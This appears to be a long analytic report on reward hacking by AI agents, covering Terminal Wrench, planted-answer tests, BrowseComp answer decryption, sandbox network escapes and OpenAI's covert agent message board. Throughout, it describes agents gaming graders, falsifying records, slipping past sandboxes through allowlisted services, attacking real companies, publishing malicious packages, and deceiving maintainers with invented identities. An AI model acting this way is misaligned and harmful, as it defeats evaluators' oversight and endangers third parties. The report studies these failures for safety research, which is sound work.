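Individual cases don't show how many tasks have such weaknesses. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for them in 1,860 command-line tasks from five public collections. They prompted agents to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended, and ran more than 40,000 trials with several models. A language model then judged whether each trial was a hack.

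This first search found 395 tasks with at least one apparent hack. The researchers ran more trials on those tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and checked some of the results by hand. They confirmed that agents could hack 331 of the tasks, or 18% of the original set. The same six researchers give a later count of 323 in the paper by Zhong and colleagues. They also checked 49 of the environments by hand and found no false alarms.

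A figure like this is an *elicited* rate, because the researchers asked for hacks. It is good evidence that exploits exist and that current models can find them. It is little evidence of how often agents would hack under ordinary instructions, because they might never look for the exploits or might decide not to use them.

It also does not show that the other 1,529 tasks are safe. The first search averaged about 21 trials per task. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of finding an exploit in each trial, it would miss the exploit in all 21 trials 34% of the time. Better models might also find exploits that these could not.

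In the second stage, 3,632 of 6,289 trials (58%) were hacks. Agents asked to hack other tasks may not succeed at that rate, because the researchers had already removed tasks on which the first search found nothing. The models also responded differently to the same request. Claude Opus 4.6 solved tasks honestly 1,027 times and hacked them 1,119 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 38 honest solutions and 1,495 hacks. These counts do not separate differences in ability from differences in willingness to cheat.

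Bercovich and colleagues sorted the hacks into overlapping classes, so one trial can count in several rows. These were the nine largest:

| Class | Trials | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passed the tests with code that had no real logic |
| Faked output | 1,071 | Produced the expected output without computing it |
| Loophole in the requirements | 849 | Followed the wording of the task but not its purpose |
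| Reading answers or tests | 529 | Looked at the grading code or the answer key |
| Replacing programs | 428 | Replaced or altered system tools or standard software |
| Oversimplified method | 339 | Used a trivial method that happened to pass |
| Changing inputs | 322 | Altered data or settings that other programs also used |
| Keyword tricks | 312 | Added unused code to satisfy a check of the text |
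| Faked measurements | 236 | Interfered with timers, counters or scoring |

Hollow implementations appeared in 62% of the hacks, while more technical attacks, such as replacing system programs, appeared in 12%. If the tests are weak enough, an agent can write a hollow implementation without altering the grader or gaining special privileges. A shell can still help by letting the agent try out its code and learn what the tests might accept. Better isolation would not prevent many of these hacks, because the problem is what the tests measure.

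One collection, SETA, supplied 241 of the 331 hackable tasks, so which classes are common also depends partly on how its designers wrote their tests.

### What agents do without being asked

To measure propensity, researchers have to give agents an ordinary task and see whether they use an exploit. Thaman did this with 13 models and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested newer models on 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder the agent could open, and installed software that recorded any access to those files. This let them detect when an agent used the planted hacks without having a person or a language model judge its behaviour.

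With the original task instructions, the models accessed the files in between 22.7% (Kimi K3) and 47.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 30.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34.5%. A general warning to avoid exploiting weaknesses cut the rate roughly in half for four of the five models, but Gemini's rose to 59.8%.

These rates don't prove that cheating has become more common since METR tested o3, because Roth and colleagues deliberately put the answers within reach. Their definition of a hack is also broad. A note in the folder identified the files as reference solutions and tests, but did not explicitly forbid the agent to open them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the full solution, told the user that it had done so and offered to redo the work without it. The monitoring software counted this as a hack, as it would have if the agent had copied the solution and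 kept quiet. The software could not detect exploits that avoided the planted files, so the models may also have cheated in other ways.

A model's hacking rate on one class of local exploit is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of the five models on *ImpossibleBench*, where an agent can pass only by cheating, and found hacking rates of 78% to 100%. On *EvilGenie*, the rates were at most 2%. GLM-5.2 hacked most often of the four when it could read planted files, but least often on *ImpossibleBench*.

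## What does network access add?

A network connection lets an agent use machines outside its sandbox, which opens four kinds of route to unearned reward. The agent can look up published answers, run code or keep files on outside computers, find exposed passwords and access keys, and use or attack other people's systems. Some of these routes may exist even when the developer thinks the agent is offline.

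### Published answers

Test designers often reuse problems that people have already solved. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent must find a flag by breaking into a system or studying files. Competitors have posted walkthroughs of many of these challenges online. CAISI, the US centre whose logs Hamin and Edelman searched, found that GPT-5 had three times used flags or walkthroughs from the web to solve a challenge, and o3 had done so once. No other model had succeeded this way. Hamin and Edelman estimate that these cases make up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

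CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software their tasks required. o3 was the only model that passed tasks after using this access to read a newer version of the code, and it did so on 2 of 498 tasks.

These counts cover only successful cheating, and CAISI found that failed attempts were much more common. AISI counted attempts in its own hacking exercises, using a language model to check each run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). AISI treats its figures as lower bounds too, because the checking model can miss cases. The rates include cheating that needs no internet connection, such as attacking the machine the agent runs on. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results,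 and it knows of no successful cheating in those results.

Another way to measure the effect is to block a website and see how far scores fall. According to CAISI's *Background*, the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up test answers and then blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the tests. Performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate help, since Hugging Face also hosts ordinary data and documentation. But the drop could also understate the problem, because models could still reach any copies on other sites.

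### An encrypted answer key

A developer can't disconnect an agent from the web when the test measures web research. BrowseComp is such a test, with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, working as a group of agents, had answered 11 of them from material about the test. In nine cases, the answer had leaked into public sources such as research papers. In the other two, the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

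The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model obtained the answers to a test called BrowseComp. The model went through a list of tests it knew and ruled one out after checking 122 of its questions. It then sent sub-agents, further copies of itself working on parts of the problem, to search for BrowseComp and its encryption method. The test's designers had encrypted the answers, but the decryption software was public and contained the key. The model wrote its own program to decrypt them. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

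According to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, the sub-agents could reach the internet only through search and fetch tools, but they could also run Python code in a sandbox. They needed the web tools to get the encrypted file and Python to decrypt it.

It also took a lot of searching. One of the two runs used 40.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*. That summary reports unintended solutions at a rate of 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one, and attributes the difference to groups using more tokens. These rates correspond to only 11 and 3 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

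The cheating barely changed the model's score. When Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and ran the 11 questions again, the model still got eight right, and its multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. An agent that copies an answer may therefore have been able to find it honestly. For the single-agent score, Anthropic marked the three answers wrong without letting the model try again, which may have been too harsh.

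### Outside computers and storage

If an agent can use the network to run code outside its sandbox, the sandbox's limits don't apply to that code. AISI found a model doing this during a hacking exercise that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside service, and tried to get into AISI's testing systems from there. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

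An agent with network access may use someone else's computer without permission. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* reports that OpenAI's agents ran code through an application on the cloud service Modal that its owner had left open to anyone, with no login required. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used the server to finish its calculations. The calculations may well have been correct, in which case a grader that checked only the result would have accepted them.

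Developers usually delete a sandbox after each rollout, but anything the agent has saved on a public website can outlast it, and later agents may find it. Agents can also use outside storage to get around limits on individual requests. For example, Anthropic restricts the length of the web addresses that some of its fetch tools accept, partly to prevent attacks that hide instructions in the address. Several Claude models got around this limit with free link-shortening services, which store the long address and give out a short one in its place.

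A developer might try to stop agents from storing information on outside websites by letting them read web pages but not post to them. This works only if every website uses different kinds of request for reading and writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* reports that a group of OpenAI agents found a wiki that accepted changes through the type of request normally used to read pages, which the restriction allowed.

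### Exposed passwords and keys

Websites sometimes send a visitor's browser an access token, a string of characters that a server accepts as permission to use its services. In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took working tokens from a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor. It then queried the map's server directly and reached data that the government normally charges for. Search Engine Journal reports a similar case involving a state agency's public dashboard, but in that case an Anthropic researcher was using the model for internal work, not testing it.

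ThaiCERT says that OpenAI's agents also used account credentials that people had exposed publicly. A list of permitted websites gives little protection against this, because the address is the same whether an agent visits a permitted site anonymously or with somebody else's credentials.

### Other people's systems

An agent can use network access to gain unearned reward even if it can reach only the machine it is supposed to work on. CAISI has an internal version of CVE-Bench, a test in which agents must exploit a particular known weakness in a server. The agent proves success by causing some visible effect, such as making the server stop responding. Several models passed without exploiting the weakness, because the grader also accepted a crash caused by overloading the server with traffic, which required no internet connection. These passes made up 4.8% of the logs, a much higher share than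 CAISI found for answers taken from the web.

With an open internet connection, an agent can involve people who have nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models worked on two simulated networks. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

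| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The shares make the runs look more independent than they were. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. Some later agents found and used the accounts and files the first agent had left on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

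That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to make them or their AI coding tools run malicious code. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI noticed the activity only because its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

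The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and AISI gives several reasons why it went so far. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope. But agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not forbidden them to deceive people or use the internet in this way, because it thought models with safety training would not need such instructions. The agents used a connection that AISI had given them for another purpose, and Scientific American stresses that none of them broke out of a sandbox.

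### Cheating or a false belief?

A model that attacks a real company during a test may be seeking an unearned score, or it may wrongly think the company is part of the test. This difference matters for the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of the runs, Claude models broke into real systems while looking for a flag. Their instructions had wrongly said that they had no internet access.

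In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company instead and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for installing a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

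These attacks fit the definition of reward hacking poorly. The exercise asked the models to break into systems, but its flag was supposed to be on a simulated machine, so they were unlikely to find it at an unrelated company. Attacking the wrong company may do serious harm without earning any reward. Opus 4.6, by contrast, looked for and found the real BrowseComp answers. Access to the correct answers gives an agent an undeserved score whether or not it understands its situation.

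The models' actions after seeing signs that their targets were real are better evidence of what they believed. The research model concluded that the company was real and stopped. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real and carried on. Anthropic explains that it assumed the real company was a permitted target, and the model stated this in its reasoning in two runs. Wrongly believing that a target is simulated is therefore different from wrongly believing that attacking it is allowed. Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered, although Anthropic's later assessment made it less clear that the model believed this.

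Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests from the same outside partner. This supports Anthropic's view that a fault in the setup gave the models their opportunity, but it doesn't explain why some models stopped and others continued.

AISI's case is different because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. The agents could still have thought that the people they contacted were fictional. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

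### Why "no internet" often means "no direct internet"

An agent in a sandbox usually needs some outside services. The common solution is an *allowlist*, a list of destinations that the sandbox may contact, with all others refused. But a service on the list may give the agent transitive access to other places. Let L be the allowlist and F(s) the set of places that service s will contact when the agent asks. The agent's reach is then at least

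R = L ∪ ⋃ F(s), for every service s in L

The agent can reach everything on the list and everything those services will connect to on its behalf. Suppose the list has three entries: a documentation site that serves only its own pages, a package mirror that downloads from one public registry, and a server that will open any web address. Because of the third entry, R includes the whole public web. Removing the package mirror would make almost no difference, because the server can fetch the same packages. If the places in F(s) also forward requests, the agent can reach even more.

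Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* (August 2026) describes a case in which the service ran the agent's own model. Prime Intellect, which builds software for training agents, wanted a simple task for testing monitoring. It put a code word in a public GitHub project, then gave agents an earlier copy without the code word or the later history, and turned off web access. The agents had to find the code word without guessing. Prime Intellect expected every model to fail and planned to add tools gradually.

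One run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, found the code word. The harness ran inside the sandbox, so the sandbox needed a connection to the inference server, which runs the model and returns its replies. The agent tested several outside addresses and found that only this connection worked. It then sent its own requests to the server, which could search the web and open remote files as part of its normal service. The agent asked further copies of the model to search and read pages, and in this way found the right GitHub account, then the project and finally the code word.

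Each request was valid, came with a valid key and used a feature that the provider offers to customers, so the agent did not have to break into the server. The mistake was to assume that the server only returns text. A harness that runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it would not need to give the agent's code this connection.

The experiment shows that the route existed, but gives little evidence of how often agents would use it. Prime Intellect reports one success among runs of three models at different reasoning settings, but doesn't give the total number of runs. The task was impossible without outside information, and the instructions told the agent to use the capabilities available in its environment, so it could reasonably have thought the route was allowed.

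Prime Intellect made F(s) smaller by updating its software to apply the allowlist to the web searches and downloads that the server performs for the agent, as well as to the sandbox's own traffic. The makers of Inspect, a testing framework, released similar fixes. Prime Intellect also found that some open-source inference servers could be made to contact private services on their own networks, which would add internal machines to F(s) along with public websites. The developers of those servers have since fixed the weaknesses.

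Package services can also give agents a route to the wider internet. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that agents used the internet mostly to install software. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but for hacking tests it still permits package installation and access to a few chosen sites. An agent that exploits a permitted service may gain more access than the exception was meant to allow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got online by exploiting shared infrastructure, and GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) identifies the weak point as a package service, the only service on the sandbox's allowlist.

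Allowlists can still work, especially when the system being protected has its own. Crosley reports in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* that network allowlisting kept the same agents out of Hugging Face's production database.

### Getting past network restrictions

In *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne's summary of an Anthropic system card describes a model that occasionally bypassed network restrictions during training and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut to its task. This is a clearer case of reward hacking than the attacks on real companies, because the data helped the model with the task it was being scored on.

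*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports a related incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Access to a chatbot gives an agent unusually broad help, because the chatbot may supply a published answer or work out a new one. If the chatbot worked out the answer, a correct result would be little evidence of the skill of the agent in training.

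*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, November 2026) describes an internal research model whose proxy, the program that passes traffic between a sandbox and the outside, had failed. The model tried to reach the internet by writing code to build network messages itself and probing services on Amazon's cloud. A proxy can check only the traffic that goes through it, so the surrounding network has to block everything else.

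Anthropic first responded to its own incidents with monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes an automatic check for models that probe their sandbox aggressively or unexpectedly get online. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, after finding more cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

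Some of those cases involved no attempt to get a better score. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of submitting a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip would have affected nobody if the model had been using a copy of the website. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic thought the model was writing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone. The police department's system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months.

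### Pretending to use a search tool

A network tool can also give an agent unearned reward when the agent ignores what the tool returns. *Proof-of-Use* calls this *tool-call hacking* and studies it in research agents, which search for information and then answer a question. Developers often train these agents with a reward of the form

R = λ · R_format + (1 − λ) · R_answer

where R_format measures whether the agent's steps and tool calls follow the required layout, R_answer measures whether the final answer is correct, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither part depends on whether the agent used the search results. If the agent already knows the answer, it can make a properly written search request, ignore the results and still earn the full reward. The developer wanted an answer based on evidence but has paid for a correct answer with a search attached.

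One test is to replace the search results with meaningless text. If the agent is only pretending to use them, its answers will stay much the same:

P(answer | question, real results) ≈ P(answer | question, meaningless results)

The researchers tried something similar with DeepResearcher, an agent trained on the usual reward. They replaced the contents of search results with the single word "content", and DeepResearcher often continued as if it had found useful information. The paper gives one example and describes the pattern as consistent, but does not report a rate.

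The researchers also trained a version of DeepResearcher with more tools. This version made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that could open the pages it found. They interpret this as another sign of tool-call hacking. This evidence is weaker than the blanked results, because an agent might search repeatedly for legitimate reasons. For example, the short summaries that a search returns might contain enough information.

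Their alternative reward requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the results helped, and to cite the ones it used. During training, the system sometimes replaces the cited text with something unrelated and measures the change in the agent's confidence that the results are helpful. If that confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7 for this part of the reward. If it does not change, the agent earns nothing for this part. A separate model also judges whether the final answer agrees with the cited evidence.

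On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, a judging model accepted 78.0% of this agent's answers, compared with 67.4% for the DeepResearcher version with more tools. The new agent had also learned from examples written by GPT-5, so the reward may not account for the whole improvement. The reward also doesn't fully prevent an agent from pretending to rely on the evidence. It tests whether the agent's judgement of the evidence changes when the evidence does, but an agent could judge correctly, cite a passage that agrees with what it already knew, and still answer from memory.

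## What does communication between agents add?

When agents can exchange messages, an exploit found by one can be used by all the others, and what an agent learns can outlast its rollout. A group can divide up work that no single agent could finish. Some agents can run experiments that ruin their own chance of a good score but give the others useful information. Even if the designers provided no way to communicate, agents may be able to leave messages in a service they share.

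### Sharing a discovery

Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in a thousand chance of finding a certain exploit. If they work alone, 1.2 of them will find it on average. If they share every find, all of them will have it as soon as one does, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,200 ≈ 70%

The chance that at least one agent finds the exploit is 70% whether or not agents share what they find, but sharing raises the average number of agents that have it from 1.2 to about 840.

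This assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, that a discovery reaches everyone before their rollouts end, and that the exploit works on everyone's task. Attempts by copies of one model may not be independent. If the 1,200 agents formed 100 groups of 12, and the members of each group always tried the same thing, the chance that any agent finds an exploit would fall to 9.5%.

Sharing matters even more when an exploit needs several pieces of knowledge, such as a server's address, a password and a weakness in the server's software. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of finding each of three pieces. The chance that at least one of the 1,200 agents finds all three is 0.12%. If they pool their finds, the chance that the group gets all three is above 99.99%, provided that agents post pieces they can't yet use.

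### Learning a trick from another agent

A shared exploit raises scores only if the agents that learn of it are willing and able to use it. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in about half of its submissions after three examples from a cheating model and in 84.9% after ten, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. The examples came from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small open model, so a weak agent can pass a trick to a much stronger one.

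The form of the trick also mattered. The Qwen model mostly used a settings file that looked like an ordinary part of the testing software. A second small model mostly ended the tests early, and ten of its examples led to hacks in only 18.6% of Opus 4.7's submissions.

GPT-5.5 was less resistant to reward hacking when researchers gave it an error report after each failure and let it revise its code. On tasks it had failed at first, it then produced at least one hack 14.5% of the time with three examples and 24.9% with ten. These rates varied widely between repeats and exclude tasks it passed on the first try, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, testing only its first answers would have missed these hacks.

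Agents can also pass on a hack without showing code. In another experiment, the same Qwen model wrote plans in ordinary language for other models to carry out. Llama 3.3 70B produced a hack on 40.9% of problems when the planner could revise its advice after each failure. With an honest planner, no model produced a hack on more than 1% of problems.

A trick can outlast the agent that introduced it. Hu and colleagues set up chains in which each agent saw passing submissions from the agent before it, and only the first agent saw the original cheat's work. They showed that a rare trick spreads along such a chain if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, where

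R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it hacks when exactly one of them is a hack, and u is its chance of passing when none of them is. If a small share x of the passing submissions are hacks, an agent sees one with probability about kx, and both sees one and produces its own with probability about kxθ. Dividing kxθ by u, the share of attempts that pass, gives Rx, the share of hacks among the next set of passing submissions.

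Suppose agents see five examples and θ is 10%. On easy tasks with a pass rate of 80%, R is 0.625, and a 1% share of hacks shrinks to about 0.6%. On hard tasks with a pass rate of 25%, R is 2, and the share doubles, because hard tasks produce fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. The formula assumes that agents receive random examples and never hack without seeing a hack first.

The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Honest solutions generally diluted the hacks across the full set of tasks, but the hacks persisted in several chains on hard tasks. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, the hacks and the code comments justifying them became more common, and the comments grew more persuasive. The researchers did not retrain the model between steps, so the hacks spread only through the text that agents passed on.

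A Google DeepMind case study shows how quickly an exploit can spread through a larger group. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 agents that had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agents could post on a public board, message each other and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted.

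The agents honestly proved 37 of the conjectures in about an hour. One agent then discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture, which made the statement trivially true without changing its text. The grader accepted the fake proofs, the system put them in the library, and other agents copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had claimed all 34 remaining conjectures.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, and five of those had refused at first. They had been told that the system would detect any cheating, but they could see other agents cheating without consequences. Each conjecture also went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents were running out of problems. Import AI (2026) quotes an account of agents that turned to cheating after repeatedly losing problems to fake proofs. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent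 runs. But this case study had no controlled comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the library from that of the competition.

### A message board with 1,200 users

The agents in DeepMind's study competed, whereas a much larger group of agents mostly cooperated in the events leading to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examInes the message board that this larger group had built at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.

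OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but in the week the investigators studied, about 1,200 of them used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they used the board to look for a cheat that would work for all of them.

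The board let agents pass on knowledge before their rollouts ended. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent learned from the file that the founder had already inspected one piece of software, so it didn't repeat the work. The board also helped when an agent's container reset, because a reset could return the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board in place.

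The newcomer became the group's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. It directed agents to try replacing their target programs with easier ones, interfering with the grader and falsifying records of their actions.

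The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could own a shared file, ask others to hold off changing it or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding after its file disappeared. Another agent announced a countdown, received no objection and put a backup in place. The owner later accepted this. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

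After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents set up cryptographic signatures for their messages, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. This is consistent with Anthropic's assessment that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

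### Experiments that ruin an agent's own task

An agent can't normally find out how its work is graded, because its run ends when it submits. One agent on the board proposed leaving a small program behind to report back once grading began. This could disrupt the grading and make the agent fail, and the agent would never see the result. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it anyway. After many failures, one program revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. The agent that had proposed the idea removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its score outweighed the benefit.

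Other agents tried to shut down their own target programs, hoping to get easier versions in their place. If this failed, the agent could not get the original back and would almost certainly fail its task. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others with little budget left and pressuring reluctant ones. One agent agreed to an experiment despite still having a very large budget.

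Even a failed experiment could help the group. When one agent tried to force its container to reset and never reported back, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat it.

Such experiments can make sense for a group but not for a single agent. Suppose an agent gives up a 5% chance of passing, and the information raises the chances of 1,199 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The group loses 0.05 expected passes and gains about 1.2, but an agent interested only in its own score would refuse. Many agents on the board wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their peers, although some also thought they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose.

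### How much did the coordination help?

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents built easier versions of many target programs, gained more flexible access to the internet and eventually obtained administrator access to the service that hosted the board. But the agents never got the test to use their easier targets, and the investigators saw no general way of fooling the grader during the period they studied.

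Yet the group had already found a cheat that would have worked. Within an hour of the board's launch, one agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags, and another later confirmed this against a real flag. Any agent could then calculate its own flag without breaking into anything, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The board spread this mistaken belief as effectively as the discovery, and much of the group's later work went into getting around the check they expected.

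The agents made other shared mistakes. After a few waves of container resets, some thought they had found a pattern and predicted when the next wave would come. They persuaded other agents to speed up their plans, but no reset came at the predicted time.

Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They had no comparable set of agents without a board. Their strongest evidence that coordination helped comes from the experiments on the grader, because an agent working alone could not have received a report after its own run had ended. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, so nobody knows what the group would have achieved with more time.

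The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the evidence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They spent about $400,000 in computing credits, mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol agents that classified and summarised the material. These agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early graph and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which Wijk and colleagues warn may have made those agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

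GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them. The number of messages is more reliable than the account of why agents sent them, because the investigators could count the messages in the board's records.

### How a shared service becomes a channel

Two agents can communicate through any service where one can make a change that the other can notice, even if the graph of their environment has no arrow between them.

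According to OpenAI's report, an earlier version of the board began by accident two months before the attack. An agent with a blocked task tried to reach the internet through the service that supplied software packages. It failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent in another training run was missing a file it needed. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes, and over time added their own.

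OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for installing software. That login also let them write to the service, so they did not need to exploit a weakness.

In early July, OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the old messages, and restricted the requests that agents could make. Within days, agents had found new ways to communicate, including creating folders with messages as their names. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had first noticed each other through traces of the packages others had installed. A service can therefore reveal other agents before any of them tries to send a message.

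Deleting the messages also did not undo the model's training. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier board existed. The new board may therefore have come partly from habits the model learned in training, as well as from what its agents worked out during the test.

### Unauthorised communication during training

OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the incident to see how this habit had developed. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to exchange, became much more common.

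Suppose ten in every 10,000 rollouts involve unauthorised messages throughout training, but the number that share forbidden data rises from one to six. A developer who tracked only the total would miss this change, even though far more of the messages now help agents cheat.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to training with an official collaboration tool. It trains its most advanced models to divide work among several copies, which exchange information through the tool. OpenAI believes the models learned from this that working with other agents is useful, and acted on it when the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, agents found notes that others had left in shared services, often as reminders to themselves or as tests, and concluded that they could collaborate there. Training then reinforced the behaviour.

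This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require similar training runs with and without the collaboration tool. It also explains where the habit came from better than why only the serious forms increased. That may be because exchanging answers earns more reward than exchanging greetings, so training would favour it even if the initial habit had another source.

Searching written reasoning can also miss cases. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, two of the four models trained to cheat wrote reasoning that hid or disguised nearly all their hacks, although the training didn't reward this. OpenAI's models may be more open in their reasoning, but the company's figures probably still leave out some unauthorised messages.

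### Using the same channels to stop cheating

OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself, because agents that share information can work faster and divide up large tasks. Communication can also help agents catch each other cheating. In DeepMind's study, 24% of the agents objected to the fake proofs. One inspected the shared library, worked out what had happened and warned three others. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and told everyone on the public board. According to The Next Web, the researchers believe that cutting off communication would have removed this scrutiny without preventing the cheating. Their claim about the cheating goes too far, because although the first agent would still have found the exploit alone, the others would have had no library to copy it from.

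The agents at OpenAI raised far fewer objections than DeepMind's. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some saw no way to report, whereas DeepMind's agents had an address for complaints, although nobody read the complaints during the run. Competition may also have made DeepMind's agents more likely to object, since every fake proof took a problem away from the honest agents, while a successful cheat at OpenAI seemed likely to help every agent on the board.

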